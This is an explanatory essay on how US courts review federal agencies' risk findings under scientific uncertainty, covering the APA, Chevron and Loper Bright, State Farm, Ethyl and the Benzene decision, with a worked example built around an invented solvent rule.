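# Judicial review of agencies' risk findings under scientific uncertainty

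## How a court comes to review an agency's risk finding

In judicial review, courts in the United States check whether a federal agency has acted lawfully and reasonably. Many of the decisions they review are about risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricts chemicals, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits what workers may breathe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs are safe enough to sell. These agencies rarely have complete evidence. They work from animal tests, small studies of people, mathematical models and sometimes little more than their own experts' judgment. A company that has to pay for a restriction may argue in court that the agency did not know enough to impose it, while a health or environmental group may argue that the agency knew enough to go further. A federal safety rule for the most capable AI models would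 face the same kind of challenge, and would be harder to defend because the disasters used to justify it have not happened.

A rule here is a binding general requirement that an agency issues under power given by a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out the default steps for making a rule and the grounds on which a judge may strike it down.

### One rule, from statute to lawsuit

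Suppose Congress passes a statute that lets an agency set whatever limits on industrial solvents are "appropriate" to protect people from serious harm to their health. (The statute, the agency and everything about the solvent below are invented, but the procedure is real.) Congress often writes laws this loosely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), perhaps the main reason is that agencies have the technical expertise to work out the details of a program that Congress has only sketched.

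The agency's scientists start to worry about a solvent common in furniture glue. Rats that breathed a lot of it developed liver tumors, and a study of a few hundred factory workers found weak evidence of the same effect. The agency's engineers also think the vapor could ignite in the very large storage depots the industry has begun to build, although no such depot has ever exploded. The agency drafts a rule that would cap the amount of solvent in household glue and require ventilation in the depots.

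If the draft counts as "significant", it goes first to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews most agencies' important rules. For a rule with large economic effects, the agency must also prepare a cost-benefit analysis. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. The glue makers send a report in which a toxicologist argues that the rat tumors come from a biological mechanism that humans lack. A consumer group sends air measurements from a dozen apartments. The agency has to review all of this and may change its proposal. When it publishes the final rule, it includes a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and responds to the comments. The rule usually cannot take effect for at least another 30 days.

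The agency's responses to comments can affect whether its rule takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), in which the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the EPA had probably failed to answer one comment adequately. A lawyer for the glue makers therefore has good reason to raise every plausible objection in the comments, since any of them could be the one the agency fails to answer.

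Once the rule is final, the glue makers can sue. They could not have sued over the proposal, because under the APA courts review only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences. They also need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the agency caused and that a court could remedy. A company that must reformulate its product easily meets this requirement. The consumer group may have difficulty meeting it if it wants to argue that the cap is too weak, because a general interest in good government doesn't count as an injury and the group's members face only a somewhat higher chance of illness. Courts have struggled over whether a higher chance of harm is an injury, and Winters, in *False Certainty* (2013), describes some courts that require the plaintiff to quantify it. She objects that this can force the parties to argue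 the merits of the case before the court has agreed to hear it. The requirement also seems to favor those who want a risk rule weakened over those who want it strengthened.

When and where a challenger can sue depends on the statute. Congress often sets a deadline for challenges to a particular agency's rules, and sometimes sends those challenges directly to a court of appeals. Where Congress has set no such deadline, a challenger has six years, which under the Supreme Court's decision in *Corner Post* begin when the rule injures that challenger. A glue company founded ten years from now might therefore still be able to challenge the cap.

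### The administrative record

The judges review the administrative record, which consists of the studies, comments and analysis before the agency when it decided, and do not hold a trial on whether the solvent causes cancer. Section 706 of the APA, now part of the U.S. Code (2011), requires courts to review "the whole record". In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* that this means the full record before the official at the time of the decision.

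The Court held firmly to this rule two years later, in a dispute over a new bank. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had refused an application to open one in Hartsville, South Carolina, and had explained the refusal in two short letters. A court of appeals found the explanation too thin to review and ordered a trial at which both sides would present new evidence and a judge would make new findings. The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). It held that review had to focus on "the administrative record already in existence", and that if the Comptroller's finding could not stand on that record, the matter had to go back to the Comptroller. In *FPC v. Transcontinental Gas Pipe Line Corp* (1976), the Court applied the same logic to a contested factual claim, an alleged shortage of natural gas. The lower court had ordered an investigation into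 whether the shortage was real. The justices held that it had no power to do so because it could consider only the agency's decision and the evidence behind it.

The rationale for limiting new evidence in court is mostly that Congress gave the decision to the agency. A judge who heard new witnesses and weighed their testimony against the old studies would be making the decision rather than reviewing it. Companies and advocacy groups would also have less reason to put their best evidence in their comments to the agency if they could save it for court.

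Under the Supreme Court's 1943 *Chenery* decision, a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. If the agency justified the glue cap with the rat study alone, its lawyers cannot defend the cap in court by pointing to the factory workers.

The record rule has narrow exceptions. If the reasons for a decision are too unclear to review, a court can ask the agency's officials to explain them by affidavit or testimony. Challengers can add material if they make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

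The court therefore judges a scientific dispute on the science as it stood on the day of the agency's decision. If a large, careful study of workers appears a month after the final rule and finds no excess of liver cancer, the glue makers ordinarily cannot use it in their lawsuit. They have to take it back to the agency.

### Four kinds of question

A single challenge to a risk rule usually mixes several kinds of question, and who has the last word depends on the kind.

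| Question | In the solvent case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| What does the statute mean? | Does a power to set "limits on solvents" extend to ventilation in depots? | The court, on its own reading |
| What are the facts? | How much vapor do people breathe at home? | The agency, if the record supports its finding |
| What will happen? | How many cancers will the cap prevent over thirty years? | The agency, if its forecast is reasonable and explained |
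| What should be done about it? | Is a cap better than a warning label? | The agency, within the bounds Congress set |

The court reviews the facts, the forecast and the policy choice under either the arbitrary-and-capricious test or the substantial-evidence test. Both tests allow the court to defer to the agency, that is, to accept a judgment it might not have reached itself.

Until 2024, courts often deferred to agencies on the meaning of the statute as well. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a judge first asked whether Congress had clearly addressed the point in dispute. If it had, the judge followed what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge thought another reading was better.

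Six justices of the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal fisheries agency had required some Atlantic herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at up to $710 a day. The statute provided for such fees in certain other fisheries but did not address them in this one, and two courts of appeals had deferred to the agency. The justices relied on section 706, in which Congress told courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". An agency's reading of a statute no longer binds a judge, but the judge may still learn from it and should give it more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. The Court left in place earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. It did not decide whether the fishermen had to pay, and sent that question back to the lower courts.

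Judges still owe agencies deference on factual questions, including toxicology, after *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. *Chevron* applied only to agencies' interpretations of statutes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) points out, so overruling it did not change the review of facts or forecasts. The Supreme Court also assumed in its reasoning that courts would keep deferring on facts. It called it "telling" that Congress, in section 706, provided deferential tests for an agency's policymaking and factfinding but none for questions of law.

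The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* fits this reading. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices voted 8-0 to reverse a lower court that had given a federal agency too little deference over its environmental review of a railway. The law firm Fredrikson notes that, under the opinion, courts should be most deferential to an agency's "predictive and scientific judgments" in such reviews. The statute in that case only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so the decision is weaker authority in cases about rules that ban or limit something.

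*Loper Bright* could still matter for a risk finding at the border between law and policy. Howard Shelanski, who ran the White House review office under President Obama, gave an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025). He said the statistical link between coal dust and the lung disease silicosis is science, but what level of dust counts as "dangerous" is policy, and the line between policy and law is not always clear. In the invented statute, the word "serious" raises this problem. The agency will argue that experts should judge whether a one-in-100,000 lifetime chance of liver cancer is serious harm, while the glue makers will argue that the answer depends on what Congress meant.

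Under *Loper Bright*, the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency discretion, either through a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable" or by expressly leaving a term for the agency to define. One of the Court's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that term in its regulations. In such cases the judge decides how far the discretion extends and then checks only that the agency reasoned properly within it. A power to set "appropriate" limits therefore probably leaves the solvent agency a fair amount of room, but it is less certain that the phrase "serious harm" does.

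Opinions differ about how much will change in this border zone. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the majority had taken over every open issue of regulatory law, "no matter how expertise-driven or policy-laden". Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (2025), thinks the practical effect will be small, partly because the Court left open what judges should do with mixed questions of law and fact, many of which call on an agency's expertise. Bolinder, in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (2026), worries that judges will blur the two stages of review, either by letting deference affect their reading of the statute or by second-guessing policy choices that belong to the agency. Although he worked on the fishermen's brief in *Loper Bright*, he wants review of an agency's reasoning to be extremely deferential once the court has settled the law.

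Challengers can also turn a dispute over risk into a question of law by invoking the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. If the Court decides that the doctrine applies to a rule and finds no such authorization, the rule fails no matter how strong the science is.

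### Three kinds of uncertainty

The solvent rule involves at least three kinds of scientific uncertainty, and each poses a different problem for the agency. Lawyers and judges tend to speak of them as one thing, and the APA contains no separate test for each.

Some uncertainty exists because nobody has collected the data yet. An agency might have air measurements from only a dozen apartments when it could get a thousand more in a few months for a modest sum. A challenger will ask why it didn't, and the dispute is then about whether the agency could reasonably act without them.

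Disagreement between scientific models is harder to resolve. The rats breathed far more solvent than anyone does while gluing a chair, so the agency has to extrapolate to lower doses. If it assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, household use might cause a few hundred cancers over a generation, but if it assumes that the body repairs the damage below some threshold, household use might cause none. Both models can fit the same rat data, and an experiment large enough to tell them apart at household doses may be impractical.

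This choice arises within a standard procedure called quantitative risk assessment, which Winters breaks into four steps. Analysts identify the hazard, estimate how the chance of disease changes with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people encounter, and combine the results into an overall figure for the risk. She complains that the figure looks objective but rests on policy choices made along the way, such as which curve to use. More analysis doesn't necessarily help. Jonathan Samet, an epidemiologist who spoke at the National Academies workshop, observed that two pooled analyses of studies on the same subject can reach different results, and that people can interpret even the same pooled analysis differently.

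The depot explosion belongs to a third category, events with no track record. Suppose 40 of the new depots have each run for five years without an explosion, a total of 200 depot-years. If each depot had a 1.5 percent chance of exploding every year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no explosions in that time (0.985 multiplied by itself 200 times is roughly 0.05). So by the usual statistical convention, the record cannot rule out a risk that high, which would mean an explosion about every 20 months across the 40 depots. The record is also consistent with a risk of one in a million. The agency's engineers have to argue instead from the temperature at which the vapor ignites, how air moves through a building of that size, and accidents with similar chemicals. The glue makers will call this speculation, and the agency has no past explosions to cite in reply.

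## Arbitrary-and-capricious review and substantial-evidence review

Whether the depot rule survives depends on how much support the judges demand for the engineers' reasoning. Section 706 of the APA lists several grounds for striking down agency action, and two of them supply the usual tests of evidence and reasoning. Paragraph (A) requires a court to set aside action it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. This default test governs most rules. Paragraph (E) requires a court to set aside action "unsupported by substantial evidence", but it covers only decisions an agency makes after a formal, trial-like hearing. Congress has also written substantial-evidence tests into particular statutes, including ones on workplace safety, flammable fabrics and consumer products, and those tests can apply to ordinary notice-and-comment rules too.

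The word "substantial" is a little misleading, because a finding can pass the substantial-evidence test even if the reviewing judge thinks it is probably wrong. In 1935 Congress made the federal labor board's findings conclusive "if supported by evidence", and the Supreme Court, as Open Casebook's *Review of Fact* recounts, read "evidence" to mean "substantial evidence". In 1938 the Court explained that this meant evidence a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support the conclusion. Under another version of the test, a finding has substantial evidence behind it if a judge in a jury trial would have to let the jury decide the point. The reviewing judge must still take the contrary evidence into account, because a study that looks adequate alone may look much weaker beside the others.

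The APA does not define "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court gave the words their working meaning in 1983, in a case about seatbelts.

### The repeal of the airbag rule

In 1967 the Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seatbelts in all new cars. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without requiring them to do anything. These were airbags and automatic belts. An automatic belt stays attached to the inside of the car and moves into place on its own.

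In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), Justice White counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the federal standard for protecting car occupants in crashes. One early version let carmakers install an interlock that kept the car from starting until people buckled up. Drivers disliked it so much that Congress barred the Department of Transportation from requiring it or accepting it as a way to comply. A transportation secretary suspended the passive-restraint requirement in 1976 because he expected public resistance. The next secretary reinstated it in 1977, letting carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, starting with large cars in model year 1982. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which administered the standard for the department, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths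 and over 100,000 serious injuries a year.

In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA repealed the requirement before it took effect. The agency still thought the technology worked, but manufacturers had changed their plans. NHTSA had expected them to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in 40 percent. They now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and most of those belts could easily be detached and left that way. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use, so it considered the cost of about $1 billion unreasonable. It also worried that an expensive and ineffective requirement would turn the public against later safety measures. State Farm and a trade association of insurers sued.

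The carmakers argued that a court should review a repeal as lightly as it reviews an agency's refusal to make a rule in the first place. The Court disagreed and applied the same test to repealing a safety standard as to issuing one. Under that test, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". White then listed four grounds on which a rule is normally arbitrary:

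- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- Its decision is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor agency expertise could account for it.

Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, and they should uphold a badly written decision if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning.

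All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had not justified abandoning airbags. If people were going to detach the automatic belts, that was a reason to stop accepting those belts, not to give up on airbags, which the agency still described as effective. Requiring airbags in every car was the obvious alternative, but NHTSA did not discuss it in its statement. The lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but under *Chenery* these came too late. White added that agencies do not have to consider every conceivable policy, but this option was already part of the standard that NHTSA was repealing.

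The justices split 5–4 on the belts, and the agency came much closer to winning. The best data came from cars already on the road. Belt use in Volkswagen Rabbits was 34 percent with manual belts and 84 percent with automatic ones. NHTSA discounted these figures because the Rabbits had interlocks and because people who bought such cars were not typical drivers. Its first reason looks weak, since General Motors sold its 1980 Chevettes without the interlock and belt use still rose from 31 to 70 percent. The Court nevertheless let the agency decide how far the field studies applied to other cars. It also agreed that serious uncertainty about whether a rule will work can justify repealing it, even with no direct evidence that it will fail.

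The majority objected that NHTSA had cited "substantial uncertainty" without analyzing what it did know. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone disconnects it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and inertia might lead them to leave automatic belts connected. NHTSA had not addressed this point or separately analyzed nondetachable automatic belts. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, thought the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. He also thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reweighing costs and benefits.

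NHTSA could probably have justified its doubts about detachable belts with a few more pages of analysis. The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering airbags. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation then required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

*State Farm* requires more of agencies than some readers of the APA would like. Bolinder, who accepts the decision but wants courts to apply it very lightly, cites a 1936 opinion in which Justice Cardozo said an agency's order had to look like "the expression of a whim" before a court could call it arbitrary. NHTSA had done more than act on a whim, since it had held hearings and published its reasons, but it still lost. The Court also refused to equate the arbitrary-and-capricious test with the minimal rationality that judges require of Congress's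 statutes.

### How much science judges should learn

Arguments about catalytic converters or blood chemistry are harder for most people to follow than arguments about why drivers forget their seatbelts. In the 1970s, two judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, disagreed about how deeply judges should examine such technical evidence.

The judges divided in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Congress had ordered steep cuts in emissions from 1975 cars but allowed the EPA to grant a one-year delay if, among other conditions, the necessary technology was not available. The carmakers submitted tests to show that it wasn't. The EPA adjusted their data using its own method, predicted that the cars would comply, and refused the delay.

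Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the majority, criticized each step of this prediction. The EPA had assumed that emissions from Ford's cars would improve between 4,000 and 50,000 miles, whereas the National Academy of Sciences had used a deterioration factor of 2.5. The agency had dropped some readings from a Chrysler test car as unrepresentative, and had applied a 10 percent adjustment for lead in gasoline without explaining the figure's source. For General Motors, it had taken the raw emissions of a GM engine and assumed that catalysts tested mainly on Fords would clean them equally well. The forecast was therefore based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. Leventhal sent the decision back to the EPA. He admitted in a footnote that the judges did not fully understand one dispute about the engine tests, and thought some such gaps were unavoidable.

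Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the decision should go back to the EPA but disagreed with Leventhal's reasoning. He wrote that he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations, deterioration factor adjustments, and the like" to say whether the EPA's approach was statistically valid. He wanted judges to require better procedures, including a limited right to cross-examine, so that opposing experts could challenge the agency's methods before the case reached a court.

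Judges Bazelon and Leventhal took up the argument again in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), in which the full D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in gasoline after a three-judge panel had rejected them. Both voted for the EPA. Bazelon thought the panel's mistake showed why "technically illiterate judges" should not weigh scientific evidence, since judges on either side could produce plausible-sounding but simplistic reasons. Leventhal, who summed up his position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no," replied that Congress had given agencies broad powers, and courts had allowed it, on the understanding that judges would check how agencies used them. He argued that judges could learn enough technical background to do this, as they do in patent cases, and feared that without it their approval would be "a charade".

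*Ethyl* gives Bazelon's worry some support. The majority went through the lead studies one by one in long appendices and found the EPA's reading sound, while three dissenters examined the same record and found a "paucity of scientific evidence" and gaps in the agency's logic. But two years later, in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a nuclear power case, the Supreme Court took away much of Bazelon's remedy by holding that courts may not impose extra procedural requirements on agencies. Judges were left with the sort of questions Leventhal had asked, about whether the agency looked at the data and whether its conclusion followed. *State Farm* adopted a version of these questions for all rules, which lawyers call hard-look review.

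Fisher (1998), in *Risk, Expertise and Judicial Review*, argues that courts came to see an expert agency as an analytical fact-finder, when regulating risk calls for deliberation and problem-solving. She blames that view for the "ossification" of rulemaking, meaning that rules become slow and difficult to make.

### Whether substantial evidence is the stricter test

Companies challenging a rule often prefer substantial-evidence review because they expect it to be tougher on the agency. In the early 1980s, the Federal Reserve allowed Citicorp to sell certain data-processing services and issued a rule allowing other bank holding companies to do the same. A trade association of data-processing firms challenged both decisions and asked the court to apply the substantial-evidence test to both. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that it made no difference whether the court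 applied that test or the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors*, Scalia (1984) held that the two tests are "one and the same" on factual support. He reasoned that a factual judgment is arbitrary if it rests on evidence too weak to put before a jury. In his view, paragraph (E) adds only that, after a formal hearing, the agency must find its support in the closed record of that hearing. In ordinary rulemaking, the agency must publish its most critical factual material for comment, but the record may also contain material the challengers never saw.

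He also argued on practical grounds that if substantial evidence were the stricter test, the order about Citicorp would need more proof than the rule, even though the order concerned one company and the rule affected every bank holding company in the country.

Scalia's claim was only about factual support. An agency with plenty of evidence can still act arbitrarily, for example by abruptly departing from its precedents without saying why. He also left open the possibility that Congress meant something stricter by "substantial evidence" in a particular statute. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had read the Consumer Product Safety Act that way in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive* (1978). Scalia doubted that this reading had much appeal. A stricter test would have to fall between evidence a jury could accept and evidence that makes a finding more likely than not, and he called any standard in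 that gap "ineffable".

In 1991 the Fifth Circuit again described substantial evidence as the more rigorous test when it struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. The courts do disagree, but support for the stricter reading comes mainly from one court and is decades old. Scalia could already cite a 1979 opinion describing his position as the "emerging consensus" among the appeals courts. The minority view still matters in practice because challengers can often choose where to sue.

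### The Supreme Court since 2009

The Court has never overruled *State Farm*, but its more recent decisions differ in how much they require of an agency. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had decided, after years of greater leniency, that a single swear word could make a broadcast indecent. The Court upheld the change 5–4 in an opinion by Justice Scalia. An agency changing its policy must know that it is doing so and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself in more detail if its new findings contradict its old ones or if people have relied heavily on the earlier policy. The majority also did not demand data showing that swearing on television harms children, because nobody could run the controlled experiment that would settle the matter. This reasoning helps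 any agency regulating a harm it cannot ethically or practically test.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in the agency's favor in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The FCC had loosened its limits on owning several local media outlets and predicted that this was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. Its data had gaps, and two studies in the record appeared to show that earlier loosening had reduced such ownership. The justices unanimously upheld the decision because the FCC had admitted the gaps, had repeatedly asked for better data without getting evidence of harm, and had considered the two studies and interpreted them differently. The Court added that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies.

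Commentators disagree about whether *Prometheus* changed the law. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that agency action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained" and fall within a "zone of reasonableness". The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021) treats this as little more than a restatement of a basic principle. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh quietly rephrased the arbitrary-and-capricious standard in FCC v. Prometheus* describes it as novel.

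*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) interrupted any turn toward leniency. According to ELR's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the EPA had written a single plan to cut ozone pollution drifting out of 23 states. It chose the control measures that would be most cost-effective at improving air quality downwind, assuming that all 23 states would take part. The plan also provided that if a state dropped out, the same measures would still apply to the rest. Court orders in other cases then removed about half the states from the plan, at least temporarily. Commenters had asked whether the same measures would still be the most cost-effective if fewer states took part, and five justices thought the EPA had not properly answered. Justice Gorsuch allowed that there might be a good answer, but wrote that "it does not appear in the final rule", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending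 EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan* (2024). Mayer Brown (2024) reports that the four dissenters thought the challengers' argument was underdeveloped and the case too technical and dependent on its facts for emergency relief.

The Supreme Court favored agencies again in two 2025 decisions. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the FDA had refused to let companies sell flavored liquids for e-cigarettes, finding that they had not shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the attraction for young people. The Fifth Circuit thought the agency had changed its evidence requirements after the companies applied. The justices unanimously disagreed on the main points and found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance. They sent back the question of whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had made any difference. The Court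 deferred more emphatically in *Seven County*, the railway case. The lower court had faulted the agency for not studying the oil drilling and refining that a new line in Utah might encourage. The Supreme Court held that the agency could decide how far to trace such effects, so long as its choices fell within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

*Prometheus* and *Ohio* came out differently partly because the FCC admitted its data were weak, while the EPA, in the majority's view, failed to address a gap in its reasoning that commenters had pointed out. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since four justices thought the challengers in *Ohio* were unlikely to win. It may also matter that *Ohio*, which the agency lost, was the only one of these five cases to involve a costly new rule to protect public health. The ruling only put the plan on hold while the litigation continued, though.

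### One good study against two weak ones

To see how the tests apply to evidence, suppose the solvent agency now has better data. A large study followed 6,000 factory workers, measured how much vapor they breathed, and found 60 cases of liver cancer where 30 would be normal. Two small studies of 300 workers each found no excess, but neither measured exposure. The agency finds that the solvent causes liver cancer in workers, and the glue makers reply that two of the three studies contradict this finding.

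Counting studies is a poor way to evaluate this record. With a normal rate of 0.5 percent, each small study should find an average of 1.5 cases if the solvent is harmless and three if it doubles the risk. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare events, a study that should average three cases will find two or fewer about 42 percent of the time. Both studies would do so about 18 percent of the time (0.42 × 0.42). The small studies are therefore weak evidence against the finding, because they could easily have missed a doubling of the risk.

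On Scalia's view, the finding has enough factual support under either test because a reasonable person could believe the large study, even if another reasonable person might believe the small ones. In *Consolo v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1966), an appeals court had overturned an agency's award, in effect because substantial evidence supported the opposite conclusion, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach.

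The agency still has to explain why it discounted the small studies, and *Ethyl* shows one way to do so. The lead companies relied on a study of London taxi drivers that found no significant difference in blood lead between the day and night shifts. The EPA gave it little weight because the researchers had never measured the lead in the air the drivers breathed, and relied more on a study of women living at different distances from a highway, in which those closest had about a third more lead in their blood. The court accepted both judgments. A similar paragraph about the solvent studies, including the arithmetic, would probably be enough.

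If the agency doesn't address the small studies, it could lose on the same evidence. The glue makers will have submitted both studies with their comments, so a court could hold, as in *State Farm*, that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. A judge who follows the Fifth Circuit's stricter reading might also ask whether one unreplicated study is enough to justify a costly rule, however well the agency explained its decision.

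All this assumes that the judge can tell which study is better. The glue makers' lawyers will argue that the large study failed to account for drinking, or that its exposure measurements came from only a few of the plants. A judge who follows Leventhal would learn enough epidemiology to see whether the agency had answered these objections sensibly. Bazelon would have wanted the experts to question one another before the agency decided, but since *Vermont Yankee* a court can't order that unless some law already requires it.

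## The requirement to show a significant risk

So far the solvent agency has only had to show that the solvent causes liver cancer. If the agency were OSHA and the rule set a workplace health limit, that wouldn't be enough. Since 1980 OSHA has also had to find that workers face a significant risk at the exposures the law already allows, and that a new limit would reduce it. This requirement comes from a case about benzene in which five justices agreed that OSHA's rule was invalid but disagreed about why.

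### OSHA's benzene limit

Benzene is a liquid that evaporates quickly and goes into motor fuels, solvents and pesticides. In 1971 OSHA limited workers' exposure to 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. By then studies were linking the chemical to leukemia, but at much higher doses. One series of cases involved Turkish shoemakers exposed to 150 to 650 ppm.

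In 1977 federal researchers sent OSHA a study of workers exposed to benzene at two factories in Ohio. Seven of the 748 workers had died of leukemia, when 1.4 deaths would be expected. The study mistakenly suggested that exposures had generally stayed below 15 ppm, although a 1948 survey of one of the plants had found levels well over 100 ppm. OSHA used the study to justify an emergency limit of 1 ppm, which the Fifth Circuit blocked, and then proposed the same figure as a permanent limit.

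Under its policy on carcinogens, OSHA assumed that no safe level existed unless someone had demonstrated one, and it set the limit at the lowest level feasible for industry. It therefore asked for comments only on whether 1 ppm was that level, not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

The evidence of harm at or below 10 ppm was thin. A Dow Chemical study found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal, and those three had apparently been exposed to no more than 2 to 9 ppm. The researchers warned that other chemicals might have caused the deaths, and they had found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. An industry witness drew a dose-response curve, which relates exposure to the chance of disease, and estimated from it that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers.

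OSHA rejected the curve, partly because nobody knew how much benzene the workers in the older studies had breathed. It also said it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any case. It called the benefits "likely to be appreciable" but gave no number. It estimated that employers would spend about $266 million on equipment and roughly $200 million on first-year operating costs, and that 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

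### The plurality's test

The Fifth Circuit struck down the permanent limit too. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene decision. Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side when no opinion has a majority.

The dispute concerned two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. One defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The other covers toxic materials and requires OSHA to protect every worker from "material impairment" of their health or abilities, but only "to the extent feasible". The government argued that the second provision controlled and that the definition added almost nothing.

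Stevens read the definition as requiring OSHA to find that a workplace poses a significant risk before it issues any permanent standard. He reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Without this requirement, he thought, OSHA would have enormous power over American industry, because government researchers had already listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens. He also noted that OSHA had been inconsistent in excusing workplaces below 0.5 ppm from monitoring and medical examinations, since its policy implied that some people there were at risk.

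Under the opinion, OSHA must show by substantial evidence that long-term exposure at the existing limit "more likely than not" presents a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. He added that if regularly breathing gasoline vapor that contains 2 percent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it.

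These figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to OSHA to decide, at least initially, where between them a risk becomes significant. He accepted in a footnote that this would be largely a policy judgment. Under his opinion, OSHA does not have to calculate an exact probability or prove its case with anything close to scientific certainty. It may use cautious assumptions that risk overprotecting workers, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. OSHA lost because it had relied on its no-safe-level policy instead of making a finding about the risk at 10 ppm.

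The industry's own estimate might have been enough for a finding of significant risk. Two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000 for each worker, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. That is half the risk that Stevens said a reasonable person might well consider significant. If OSHA had accepted the estimate for the sake of argument and explained why 1 in 2,000 was too high, it would have had a much better case.

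### Powell, Rehnquist and Marshall

Justice Powell joined most of Stevens's opinion but not the part with the burden of proof and the two reference points, so that part had only three votes. He thought OSHA had at least tried to show a significant risk, and although he called the question close, he agreed that it had failed. In his view, OSHA should quantify the risk where reasonable methods exist. Where none exist, it may find a significant hazard on the weight of expert opinion if it has substantial evidence that the risk can't reasonably be quantified. He would also have required a standard's costs to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits.

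Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on different grounds. He thought Congress had avoided a hard choice between weighing lives against industrial resources and protecting life at almost any cost by writing "to the extent feasible". He called that phrase "a legislative mirage" that readers could interpret however they wanted. Because the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, he would have struck down the provision for any substance without a known and achievable safe level.

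Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, called the significant-risk requirement a "fabrication". He argued that Congress had written a specific and demanding provision for toxic substances, and that the plurality had overridden it with a general definition that nobody had mentioned in the relevant debates. His reading of the text seems to me at least as natural as Stevens's.

That is partly because the word "material", which Congress added to the provision, describes the impairment rather than how likely it must be.

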